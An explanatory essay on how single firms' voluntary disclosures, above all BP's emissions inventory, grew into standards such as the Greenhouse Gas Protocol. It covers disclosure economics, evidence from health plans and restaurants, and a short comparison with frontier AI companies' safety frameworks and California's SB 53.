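# How voluntary disclosures by single firms become industry reporting standards

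## What a reporting standard is and the stages by which one forms

A reporting standard is a written format that many companies follow when they publish information about themselves. It specifies a report's headings, what counts under each one and which units to use. Financial accounts are a familiar example. Newer standards cover greenhouse gas emissions and other environmental and social matters. Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI have also published reports on its dangers. These reports may or may not become a standard. Governments designed some reporting standards. Others began as the practice of one company or team and spread, and laws eventually made some of them compulsory.

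Emissions accounting shows how widely such a practice can spread. In 1997 the oil company BP wanted to trade emission allowances internally but had no uniform way of counting its emissions, so it wrote one within months. Green (2010), in *Private Standards in the Climate Regime*, describes this as one of the first attempts to count the emissions of a whole company. Around 2009 CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), a non-profit that gathers emissions data for investors, told Green only that more than half of the companies answering its survey used the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. In 2023, according to GHG Protocol's *About Us*, the Protocol was used by 97% of the companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms that disclosed to CDP. That figure comes from the body that publishes the standard, but Kleinman Center's *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol* gives a similar one, over 90% of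 the Fortune 500.

### The basic terms

A *voluntary disclosure* is information that a company publishes about itself without a legal duty to do so. The company can also stop publishing it. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a US government review of what AI companies publish, compares two of Meta's releases from 2023. For its language model LLaMA, Meta listed the sources of the training data with percentages, including 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, later that year, it said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data.

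The *reporting format* is the set of headings, definitions and units that a company uses in its report. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, for instance, sorts emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers those from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers all its other indirect emissions, such as those from transport or from extracting the materials it buys. A *measure* is a quantity or rating that the report gives under one of these headings, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted under Scope 1 or, in a report on AI, a model's score on a test. The distinction is useful because a format can be sensible even when one of the measures in it is poor.

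A format becomes a *reporting standard* once many companies follow it, whether from habit, by agreement or because the law requires it. A *convenor* is the body that brings companies and others together to write a standard. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol had two convenors: the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental non-profit in Washington, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), a business association in Geneva.

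An *intermediary* collects or demands reports for others and so spreads a format. For example, CDP questions companies on behalf of large investors, and 1,550 companies gave it emissions data in 2008. At the time of Green's study, CDP did not require a particular accounting method, but it strongly recommended the Protocol, and a company with no method of its own had little reason to look for an alternative.

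*Assurance* is a check of a report by someone independent of the company. The Protocol does not require it, but many companies pay for it anyway. The Center for Audit Quality's *S&P 500 Companies' Sustainability Reporting and Assurance Practices* (2025) counted 362 companies that obtained a check on at least some of their figures for 2023, including 360 whose check covered emissions. It is less clear how much reassurance these checks provide. Most of these companies chose "limited" assurance, in which the checker reports only that they found nothing to suggest the figures were wrong. "Reasonable" assurance is closer to an audit of financial accounts and costs more. Only 24% used a firm that audits public companies, a share that the Center, which represents those auditors, would like to see rise.

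### Custom, agreement and law

Some standards rest on custom alone. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. That became the usual deadline among people who do this work, though nobody has to follow it. The case stretches the definition of voluntary disclosure a little, since the flaws are mostly in other companies' products, but it is relevant because others adopted a rule that one team set for its own publications.

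Other standards are written agreements. Companies, campaign groups and government agencies developed the Greenhouse Gas Protocol together, and its text separates what a company "shall" do from what the drafters suggest. A reader can therefore check whether a report follows the standard, which is often unclear when the standard is only a custom. There is still no penalty for failing to follow it, and Green notes that nobody monitors compliance. A written agreement is also harder to change than a custom. Revising the Protocol now requires the votes of two thirds of an eleven-member board, and a separate committee then confirms that the board followed its own procedure.

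Some standards have the force of law. California's SB 253 requires US companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report their emissions. The first reports, on Scopes 1 and 2, were due on 10 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

The same text can have all of these positions at once. In *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023), the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a private body that writes reporting rules for investors' use, tells companies to measure emissions by the 2004 edition of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol unless a regulator or stock exchange requires another method. IFRS S2 has no legal force until a country adopts it. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted the ISSB's standards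 by July 2026, some of which leave their use voluntary. The Protocol, which WRI and WBCSD published, is therefore binding on some companies and optional for their competitors in other countries.

A legal requirement to follow a standard can also be relaxed or challenged in court after it is passed. Brazil made ISSB reporting mandatory for listed companies from January 2026 but in June switched to "comply or explain", which lets a company decline if it gives its reasons. In California, the day before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court let the duty to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions stand but found the Scope 3 duty probably unconstitutional. According to WilmerHale's summary, the judges reasoned that the first two scopes are facts about a company's own operations, whereas Scope 3 concerns the conduct of scattered third parties. A lower court must now decide whether the Scope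 3 provision can be removed from the statute on its own. If it cannot, the rest of the statute may be struck down too.

### The six stages

Most of the route from one company's practice to a legal duty breaks down into six stages:

1. First disclosure. One company or team publishes something that nobody obliged it to publish, in a format of its own making.
2. Imitation. Rivals publish something similar, usually with their own headings and definitions, so readers cannot yet compare the reports.
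3. Merging of methods. A convenor gets the companies, and often some of their critics, to settle on one format.
4. Spread through intermediaries. Registries and investor questionnaires ask for reports in that format, and it reaches companies that had no part in writing it.
5. Legal duty. A legislature or regulator requires the report.
6. Revision. Users find faults and the people in charge of the text change it. Sometimes they cannot, because the change would cost users too much, and a format or measure stays in use even though a better one exists. The name for that state is *lock-in*.

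The list of stages is based partly on emissions reporting, which went through them in roughly this order. Other cases fit the list less well, and a case can stop at any stage. For example, the UN Environment Programme released an emissions calculator for companies in 2000, a year before the first edition of the Protocol. According to Green, the agency never publicised it widely, and few companies adopted it.

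The 90-day deadline spread mainly by imitation. A later European Union law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets different deadlines and does not make the 90-day custom a legal requirement. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the remaining steps, which are a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. These reports go to the authorities rather than to the public, and they cover only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

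Sustainability reporting, which covers water, waste and the treatment of staff as well as emissions, stalled for years at the stage where methods merge. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) and the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) each produced a format. The Center for Audit Quality found that more than 300 companies in the S&P 500 still referred to all three in reporting on 2023. The ISSB has since taken over the work of SASB and the TCFD, while GRI remains separate. A legal duty can also fail before it begins. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024, but lawsuits kept them from taking effect, and in May 2026 the Commission proposed to rescind them.

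Another reason not to read the list as a forecast is that people write histories of the standards that succeeded. A report that one company published and nobody copied leaves little record, so the known cases almost certainly make a first disclosure look more consequential than it usually is.

### What frontier AI companies publish

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples. Which models are most capable changes over time, so a legal definition needs a fixed criterion. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, models using a very large amount of computing, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Legislators acknowledged in the text of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the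 frontier, may also pose catastrophic risks in future and may need a further law.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. The usual risks are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The company commits in advance to what it will test for, which results would call for action, and what that action would be. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. The non-profit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Their contents differ. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only eight set conditions under which the company would stop developing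 a model.

Nine of the twelve contain *capability thresholds*. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. An invented example:

> If a model breaks into our fully updated test network without human help in two or more of ten attempts, we will not release it until outside testers have spent 30 days trying to bypass our safeguards and get it to do the same, and have failed.

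The first half specifies an ability and a way to detect it, and the second half specifies what the company will then do. Most real thresholds are less precise. In the wording that METR collected, Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's is whether a model gives novices "meaningful" assistance compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Two companies could get the same result from the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

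A *system card* is the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Outsiders can look there for signs that the company kept the promises in its framework for that particular model. The term used to be broader. NTIA describes a system card as an account of how a whole AI system, often several models working together, carries out a task, and contrasts it with a "model card", which covers a single model. Developers often say that their cards follow the same research paper, but they have not adopted common methods. NTIA found that the contents varied so much that readers could not reliably compare models, or tell whether a company had left something out because it did not know or because it preferred not to say.

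In frontier AI, the legal duty to report arrived while each company was still writing in its own format, whereas emissions reporting had a common method long before California required anyone to use it. California's SB 53 obliges every frontier developer to publish a "transparency report" with each new or substantially modified frontier model, covering details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which brings the report close to a short system card, going by the description in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, though they choose its thresholds themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their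 own risk management and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

| Case | First discloser | Convenor | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | BP, which drew up its inventory in 1997 | WRI and WBCSD | Binding where countries have made IFRS S2 mandatory; California requires Scopes 1 and 2, with Scope 3 in doubt |
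| Sustainability | No single company | GRI, SASB and the TCFD separately; the ISSB has taken over the last two | 35 jurisdictions have adopted the ISSB's standards, some as voluntary; the EU has its own, which since March 2026 cover far fewer companies; the US federal rules never took effect |
| Software vulnerabilities | Google's Project Zero, for the 90-day deadline | None for the deadline | The deadline is custom; EU law separately requires reports to authorities on flaws under attack |
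| Frontier AI | Anthropic, for safety frameworks, in 2023 | No single body; METR proposed the idea, and sixteen companies pledged frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024 | California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws; in California large developers write their own frameworks |

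## Why a company discloses before it has to, and why rivals follow or stay silent

Publishing figures costs a company money, and the figures may look bad. Yet economists argue that nearly every company should publish them even without a legal duty, because investors and customers will assume the worst about one that stays silent. They call this *unravelling*. In the markets where researchers have tested it, unravelling mostly stops partway, for reasons that explain a good deal about which companies report.

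### How silence unravels

In a simple example, five firms look identical from outside but are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own worth and can prove it at no cost. Investors know the five values but not which firm has which.

1. Suppose all five stay silent. Investors will pay only the average, 60, for any of them. The firms worth 80 and 100 would do better by proving it, so they disclose.
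2. Investors now know that a silent firm is worth 20, 40 or 60, which averages 40. The firm worth 60 discloses.
3. The silent firms are now worth 20 and 40, an average of 30, so the firm worth 40 discloses.
4. Only the firm worth 20 remains. Investors can work out its value, and it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the result more directly, with a seller of closed boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the number and cannot lie about it. If the label reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". A buyer should presume that a box with no label is empty. This holds even for a monopolist with no repeat customers, where one would expect the most concealment.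 Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but not falsify it. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters.

Both proofs assume that disclosure is free, that buyers know the seller has the information and notice when it is missing, and that buyers can check the claim. Grossman's example of a claim they can't check is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, since nobody could settle what "best" means. A company's emissions, unlike apples, are hard to count until people agree on what to include. So unravelling is better at explaining how disclosure spreads once a usable measure exists than at explaining where the measure came from.

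### When disclosure costs something

Suppose each of the five firms has to pay 15 to prove its worth. The firms worth 60 and above still disclose. The firm worth 40 would keep only 25 if it disclosed, but gets 30 if it stays silent along with the firm worth 20, so neither of them discloses.

Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) works out the general case, and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a simplified version. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs *c*.

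- Better firms gain more from disclosing, so there is a cut-off, *x*. Firms above it disclose and firms below it stay silent.
- The silent firms lie evenly between 0 and *x*, so investors value each of them at the average, *x*/2.
- A firm exactly at the cut-off gets *x* − *c* if it discloses and *x*/2 if it does not. It must be indifferent between the two, so *x* − *c* = *x*/2.
- Solving this gives *x* = 2*c*.

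If disclosure costs 0.1, the bottom fifth of firms stay silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no firm discloses, because even the best would be left with no more than the 0.5 investors would pay for an average firm.

Besides the expense of measuring and checking, a company that discloses has to consider what its rivals will learn. Smith distinguishes news about a whole market from news about one firm. A company that reveals strong demand for a product invites competitors in, whereas one that reveals its own technical lead may discourage them, so the same company can sensibly be open about one matter and secretive about another. Disclosure can also be inexpensive because the company already needs the data for itself. BP needed an emissions inventory for internal trading, and compiling it had already covered much of the expense of publishing.

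Disclosure distinguishes better firms from worse ones but leaves their average value at 0.5, so as a group they lose the money they spend on it. Smith points out that, before learning its own quality, a firm would prefer to commit to never disclosing. An industry may therefore resist a reporting standard that many of its members would follow voluntarily.

### When some firms have nothing to disclose

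Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information whose release would cost the firm nothing. Part of the answer is that some managers have no such information and cannot prove that they lack it. A firm with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that never measured.

In a hypothetical group of 200 firms, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 100 of the firms have measured theirs. Disclosure is free. Firms that have measured their quality stay silent if it falls below a cut-off, *T*.

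- The silent group contains all 100 uninformed firms, whose average quality is 0.5, and 100*T* informed firms, whose average is *T*/2.
- The total quality of the group is 50 + 50*T*², spread over 100 + 100*T* firms.
- An informed firm at the cut-off gets *T* by disclosing, and must get the same by staying silent. So (50 + 50*T*²) / (100 + 100*T*) = *T*.
- Multiplying out and simplifying gives *T*² + 2*T* = 1, and so *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

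Of the 100 informed firms, 41 say nothing, and investors value them at 0.41 although they are worth about 0.21 on average. Their silence lowers the value of the uninformed firms, which investors also value at 0.41 although they are worth 0.5 on average.

The cut-off falls as more firms measure. If only one firm in ten has not measured, the same steps give a cut-off of about 0.24. This suggests that a cheap, widely known method can lead firms to report before any law requires it, because "we don't know" stops being believable. It also matches NTIA's complaint that readers of AI companies' reports could not tell whether a company lacked information or was reluctant to share it.

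### What health plans and restaurants did

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) examines three theoretical issues, one of which is why some sellers do not voluntarily disclose their quality. Much of the evidence comes from American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that mostly limit their members to a set network of doctors. In 1991 the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit, began offering to inspect and accredit HMOs. From 1996 it also invited every plan in the country to publish standardised scores, such as the share of eligible women who had received breast cancer screening.

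*Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) tracked HMOs' disclosure choices from 1991 to 1998. By the end of that period, 36% of 647 plans had sought accreditation from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA). These were the larger plans, with 69% of all HMO members. Cost may partly explain why the others did not apply, since an application cost $10,000 and preparing for it cost between $20,000 and $90,000. But only about 30% of plans took part in NCQA's release of scores each year, even though NCQA charged them nothing and they only had to collect the data.

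Jin compared some 3,000 counties, allowing for local incomes, health risks and regulation, and found that the number of competitors was related to whether health plans disclosed, contrary to the theory in its simplest form. Where more plans competed, it was more likely that at least one would seek accreditation, and the first did so sooner, but a smaller share of plans did so overall. With one extra competitor, a given plan was about 10% less likely to apply. Jin interprets this as plans using disclosure to distinguish themselves from each other. More than 60% of applicants received full accreditation and consumers seemed to ignore the detailed scores, so the fifth accredited plan in a county gained little distinction and may have done better by competing on something else. Jin acknowledges that these are correlations, and disclosing plans may instead have moved into areas with fewer competitors.

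Evidence on which plans stopped publishing scores is harder to reconcile with unravelling. McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO’s Subsequent Public Disclosure*, used NCQA's database, which lists more plans than the magazine tables Jin relied on. Of 329 plans that published scores in 1997, 161 did not publish them the next year. The odds of withdrawing were 3.6 times as high in the lowest-scoring third as in the highest.

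Both calculations above predict that the worst performers will stay silent, but neither explains these withdrawals very well. About half of the plans that withdrew still sent their scores to NCQA and refused only to have them published, so they had not saved the cost of collecting them. The plans had also published the year before, so they could not easily pass for plans that had never measured. A more likely explanation is that few customers noticed or cared. Many employers offered only one plan, patients seldom consulted the scores, and until about the time of the study NCQA would still accredit a plan that kept its scores private. Withdrawals also distort the average published score, which, as McCormick and colleagues observe, could rise while care got worse. They concluded that reporting should be compulsory, a position to be expected from one of them, who worked for the campaign group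 Public Citizen.

Good health plans can also have reasons to stay silent. Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, found that unravelling was important but incomplete among HMOs, and proposed that some plans did not disclose because a reputation for good care attracts people who are expensive to treat.

Restaurants in Los Angeles County came closer to the theory. From January 1998 county inspectors gave each restaurant a hygiene grade card after its next inspection, but cities within the county decided whether owners had to display it. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the effect on hygiene scores was nearly the same whether display was compulsory or optional. We would expect this if owners thought customers would assume that a restaurant with no card in its window had a bad grade. Conditions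 were unusually favourable to disclosure, since inspectors did the measuring and every inspected restaurant had a card. The comparison is also imperfect, because by the end of 1998 80% of the restaurants studied were in cities that had made display compulsory, and Jin and Leslie warn that the others may have been preparing for the same rule.

Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary restaurant grades in 2011, but restaurants posted their grades online after only 58% of inspections. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that restaurants with poor results generally disclosed less, as expected, but that the better A-grade restaurants also disclosed less than the weaker A-grade ones. They argue that a restaurant with a strong enough reputation can show confidence by not disclosing. If so, readers who assume that every silent firm is a bad one will sometimes misjudge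 the best firms.

### Regulation, reputation and imitation

Unravelling concerns disclosure to buyers and investors, but a company may instead be trying to influence legislators. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry that acts early to keep a law from passing. Suppose a law would be worth 15 to the public and campaigning for it would cost them 10. They will campaign. But if the industry first makes voluntary improvements worth 6, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost. Any improvement worth more than 5 is enough to prevent the campaign, so the industry has no reason to deliver the full 15.

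The public may still be better off than with no action, and both sides save the expense of a political fight. In US data on toxic chemicals, Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases more where conservation groups had more members, which they took as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. Those companies already had to report their releases, so the finding is about how much they released, not whether they disclosed it. It seems reasonable to expect the threat of regulation to encourage voluntary disclosure too, but the study did not test that.

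A company that thinks a law is coming anyway wants that law to resemble what it already does. If it does, the company avoids the expense of changing its systems, while its rivals have to change theirs. The company therefore needs to publish a method detailed enough for a regulator to adopt, whereas a company trying to prevent a law only needs to publish enough to make one seem less urgent.

Reputation matters when a company deals with the same people repeatedly, which Grossman deliberately left out. Managers often publish bad news, and research that Smith cites finds that they do so more often than the standard models can explain. They may want investors to believe them next time, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late. But Jin describes how the first firm to disclose may have to teach customers what the measure means, and rivals then benefit without doing that work. A disclosure can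 also damage the whole market. A company whose cigarettes are less addictive than its competitors' may prefer not to advertise this, since the claim reminds customers that cigarettes are addictive. The same worry could keep the safest firm in any industry with a dangerous product from disclosing. This worry does not seem to have deterred health plans, as the earliest accreditations came in the most competitive counties.

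Some companies may follow a rival without working out whether disclosure benefits them. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that when organisations have unclear goals or do not understand which methods work, they copy others that seem successful or legitimate. Consultants and staff who change jobs spread the practice, even if nobody has shown that it works. Evidence from health plans supports this only weakly. A plan with few competitors tended slightly towards the same disclosure choice as they made, but the more competitors it had, the more its choice differed from theirs. However, NCQA had already told plans what to measure and how, so they had less uncertainty to make them copy each other than organisations in a field with no agreed method.

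These motives should leave different patterns behind, though the original papers spell out only some of them and the rest is inference.

| Motive | Who discloses first | When others follow | How comparable the reports are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing quality to buyers or investors | Firms with the best results | Soon afterwards, in order of quality, down to a cut-off | Comparable if a shared measure exists; otherwise each firm picks one that flatters it |
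| Preventing a law | Large firms or trade associations under political threat | As the threat grows, and less once it fades | Poorly comparable, unless critics demand otherwise |
| Shaping a law | A firm that expects a law and has a method ready | Before legislators decide on the text | Comparable if the law adopts one method; until then, rivals promote their own |
| Reputation | Firms that deal repeatedly with the same people | On a regular schedule, including in bad years | Good across one firm's reports over time, poor between firms |
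| Imitation | A prominent firm, for reasons of its own | In clusters after the leader | Similar headings, with different methods underneath |

Companies usually have several of these motives at once, and outsiders can rarely tell them apart. None of these motives ensures that the first format is a good one. A company trying to prevent a law will publish what satisfies its critics, which may not be what they most need to know. An imitator chooses a format because of the reputation of those who already use it. A company that values its record for consistency has a reason to keep a measure even after its faults become obvious.

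Pressure to show quality can produce a poor reporting format. In a second version of his model, Milgrom supposed that the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. A company with ten possible measures and room for three would publish its best three, and its rival might publish a different three. Neither report would mislead sceptical readers, but the two would be hard to compare. If the rest of the industry copied the first company's headings, every firm would report the three measures on which that company happened to do well.

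## How company methods were merged into the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

BP's method of counting emissions was one of several that went into the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which companies, campaign groups and officials spent about three years drafting. Green wrote the fullest history of that work, relying heavily on interviews, mostly with people who had helped write the Protocol or had used it.

### From company inventories to a joint draft

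By 1997 there were methods for counting a country's emissions and for estimating how much carbon a single project, such as planting a forest, removed from the air. The project methods were mostly crude, and one was little more than a two-page questionnaire. Counting a company's emissions also requires deciding which emissions belong to it, since it may own half of a refinery, lease its trucks and buy its electricity from someone else.

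BP had to decide because it had set a target of cutting its emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. The target required a figure for 1990, so BP's staff had to reconstruct past emissions as well as measure current ones. By the end of 1997 they had inventories for 1990, 1994, 1995 and 1996.

In 1999 the cement maker Holcim surveyed its own businesses and found seven different methods of calculating emissions, which gave widely varying results for the same activities. A company-wide total would have combined figures that did not measure the same thing, and a comparison with another cement company would have been even less meaningful.

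In October 1998 BP, General Motors, Monsanto and the World Resources Institute (WRI) published a joint statement, *Safe Climate, Sound Business*. They called on companies to measure and openly report their emissions, and pledged to develop a common method, though Monsanto took no part in drafting it. WRI soon learned that the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD) had a similar project in mind. Janet Ranganathan, who led the work at WRI, told Green that two separate efforts would have been "tantamount to a distandard". In recollections published by WRI, David Moorcroft of WBCSD traces the partnership to a conversation with her in a pub. GHG Protocol, the body that now runs the standard, dates the agreement to work together to late 1997, before the joint statement, but Green puts it afterwards.

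WRI had technical knowledge, and WBCSD had member companies that might use the result. Each also gave the other credibility, since companies would have distrusted a standard from an environmental group alone, as environmental groups would have distrusted one from business alone. Companies also took part because they expected regulation. Moorcroft told them that if they left the matter to regulators, they would be "stuck with whatever comes out". The wish to shape a law seems to have mattered more at this stage than any wish to show investors a good figure.

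Anyone interested could join the drafting, and people took part as individuals rather than as delegates of their employers. Several companies tested a draft by trying to compile an inventory with it, and accounting firms reviewed it to see whether different people would get the same answer. The first edition, published in September 2001, listed more than 300 contributors from about 200 organisations. Many of them later used or recommended it.

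The early participants were mostly companies that wanted to be seen as leaders on climate change. Green thinks this is why they did not settle for the weakest text that everyone could accept. It also left the companies most hostile to climate policy with little say, and some of them seem to have sought influence later through another organisation.

### Which emissions belong to a company

Ranganathan remembers deciding which emissions a company is responsible for as one of the harder questions. Some emissions come out of a company's own chimneys, but others come from its suppliers or from customers using its products. The drafters solved this by sorting emissions into the three scopes and making only Scopes 1 and 2 compulsory for companies that claim to follow the standard.

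GHG Protocol's *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard*, the revised edition of 2004, includes figures for DHL Express Nordic, a transport company that paid other firms to carry most of its goods:

| Scope | What it covered for DHL | Tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicles and other sources that DHL owned or controlled | 7,265 |
| 2 | Generation of the electricity it bought | 52 |
| 3 | Chiefly the vehicles of its subcontractors | 327,634 |

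The standard required DHL to report only 7,317 tonnes, about 2% of the total. If DHL had bought its subcontractors' lorries, nearly all the rest would have moved into Scope 1, with no change in how the lorries were driven. Similarly, Condon (2023) argues in *What's Scope 3 Good For?* that a company that outsources a polluting process lowers its Scope 1 figure but may keep much of the financial risk, because a carbon tax on the supplier will raise the price the company pays.

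The scopes also keep the same tonne of emissions from being counted twice within a single scope. In a slightly simplified example from the 2004 edition, a power station generates 100 megawatt-hours and emits 20 tonnes. The grid company loses 5 megawatt-hours in its wires, and a factory uses the other 95.

- The power station reports 20 tonnes in Scope 1.
- The grid company reports 1 tonne in Scope 2, for the electricity lost in its wires.
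- The factory reports 19 tonnes in Scope 2.

Across the three companies, Scope 1 and Scope 2 each total 20 tonnes. Adding them would give 40 tonnes, twice what the power station emitted. Under the first edition, a grid company also counted electricity it bought to resell, so it and the factory would both have reported the same 19 tonnes in Scope 2. The 2004 revision corrected this by moving electricity bought for resale to Scope 3.

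People disagree about whom this arrangement favoured. Walenta (2021), in *The making of the corporate carbon footprint*, used archives and interviews to argue that the scopes protected companies' financial interests by defining their responsibility narrowly. Ranganathan holds nearly the opposite view, that naming Scope 3 at all extended a company's responsibility from its own operations to its whole chain of suppliers and customers. DHL's figures are compatible with both views, since it chose to report a number about 45 times as large as the one it had to report, but could have left it out. The scopes widened responsibility compared with a standard that ignored suppliers and customers, and narrowed it compared with one that made Scope 3 compulsory, though it is doubtful that many companies would have adopted a compulsory version in 2001.

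### What the drafters left open

A company with joint ventures has to decide how much of each venture's emissions to count. The Protocol offers two approaches. Under *equity share*, a company counts emissions in proportion to its stake. Under *control*, it counts all the emissions of the operations it controls and none from the others. It may define control either financially or by who runs the site.

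At the time of the 2004 edition, BP used equity share and Shell used operational control, both of which the standard allowed. Suppose they jointly owned a gas field that emitted 100,000 tonnes, with BP holding 40% and Shell 60%. If Shell ran the field, BP would report 40,000 tonnes and Shell 100,000, which is 40,000 too many. If BP ran it, BP would still report 40,000 but Shell would report nothing, leaving 60,000 tonnes unreported.

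The drafters knew about this and considered it acceptable in voluntary reports, provided that each company stated its approach. The equity share approach is closer to financial accounts and to what a company stands to lose from a carbon price. The control approach better reflects what managers can change, and the data for it are easier to get. The drafters encouraged companies to calculate their emissions both ways, but since 2004 companies have been free to report only one figure.

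The 2004 edition also introduced the word "shall" to mark requirements. For example, a company "shall" report Scopes 1 and 2 separately and use the same boundary approach at every level of its organisation. Most of the practical advice, including how to decide which Scope 3 emissions are worth measuring, went into sections labelled as guidance. The edition set no rules for conducting outside checks. These checks were optional, so a company new to the subject could publish a rough inventory without first paying an auditor.

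All this made the Protocol easy to adopt but its results hard to compare. GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* (2023) describes an early period when companies gained a reputation for environmental leadership by completing a report, and people paid little attention to its technical quality. That was reasonable while the figures mainly informed a company's own managers. Investors and regulators now want to base decisions on them, and the Institute argues that the rules must mature first.

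### How the Protocol spread

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) became a major funder of the Protocol and promised to use it in Climate Leaders, the agency's voluntary reporting programme. The EPA had no obvious alternative, because the Department of Energy's existing methods dealt with projects rather than companies. Companies took the EPA's involvement as a sign that American regulators would accept figures compiled under the Protocol. One EPA official told Green that working with WRI "gave them cover" to pursue a climate policy that the Bush administration did not share.

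Industry-specific tools adapted the Protocol to particular trades. Holcim helped to write a version for cement, which eleven companies tested in 2002, and then promoted it to competitors. Some Asian producers resisted because they already had different measurement systems, but Holcim's Bruno Vanderborght says continued discussion and peer pressure persuaded them. He estimates that the tool eventually covered nearly all cement production in the US and EU and about 65% worldwide, excluding China. In China, WRI's staff found that the word "protocol" alarmed people because it suggested compulsory action in Mandarin, according to GHG Protocol's *Looking Back on the Past Twelve Years*.

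Registries and questionnaires spread the Protocol further. Green counted about 25 major reporting programmes that used it, though the count started from the Protocol's own list of users. One of them, the Climate Registry in North America, based its method on the Protocol, the ISO standard, Climate Leaders and a Californian registry. The last three were themselves based on the Protocol, so anyone comparing several methods by then was likely to be comparing versions of it.

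The early adoption figures are more consistent than they look. Around the time of Green's study, the Protocol's website listed only 18% of the Fortune 100 as users, while CDP put use at more than half of the companies answering its survey. GHG Protocol then reported that more than 85% of the 2,487 companies in CDP's 2010 survey used the Protocol. That figure includes companies that used it only indirectly, through another climate programme, so it probably overstates how fast use was growing.

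More than 22,000 companies disclosed environmental information through CDP in 2025, up from fewer than 5,000 in 2014, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026). More than 10,000 companies have emissions targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, which requires an inventory that follows the Protocol. Climate disclosure laws in several countries now refer to the Protocol.

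### Bargaining with ISO, then and now

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, nearly produced a competing standard for company emissions, which it proposed after the first edition of the Protocol came out. Two of Green's interviewees blamed the oil and gas industry, which was active in ISO, generally opposed climate action and disliked a method written without its input. BP and Shell, which did help with the Protocol, were exceptions. Moorcroft thought ISO was mostly protecting its own role in setting standards.

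The Protocol's staff went to ISO's meetings and argued that a second standard would do everyone a disservice. They had support from WBCSD's members, and some of the companies that had helped draft the Protocol made the same argument. After about five years, ISO issued ISO 14064-1, which Green describes as almost identical to the Protocol except that it requires outside verification. The organisations agreed to promote each other's standards. Green did not have access to ISO's records of the talks, so this account comes largely from the Protocol's side, which won the negotiation.

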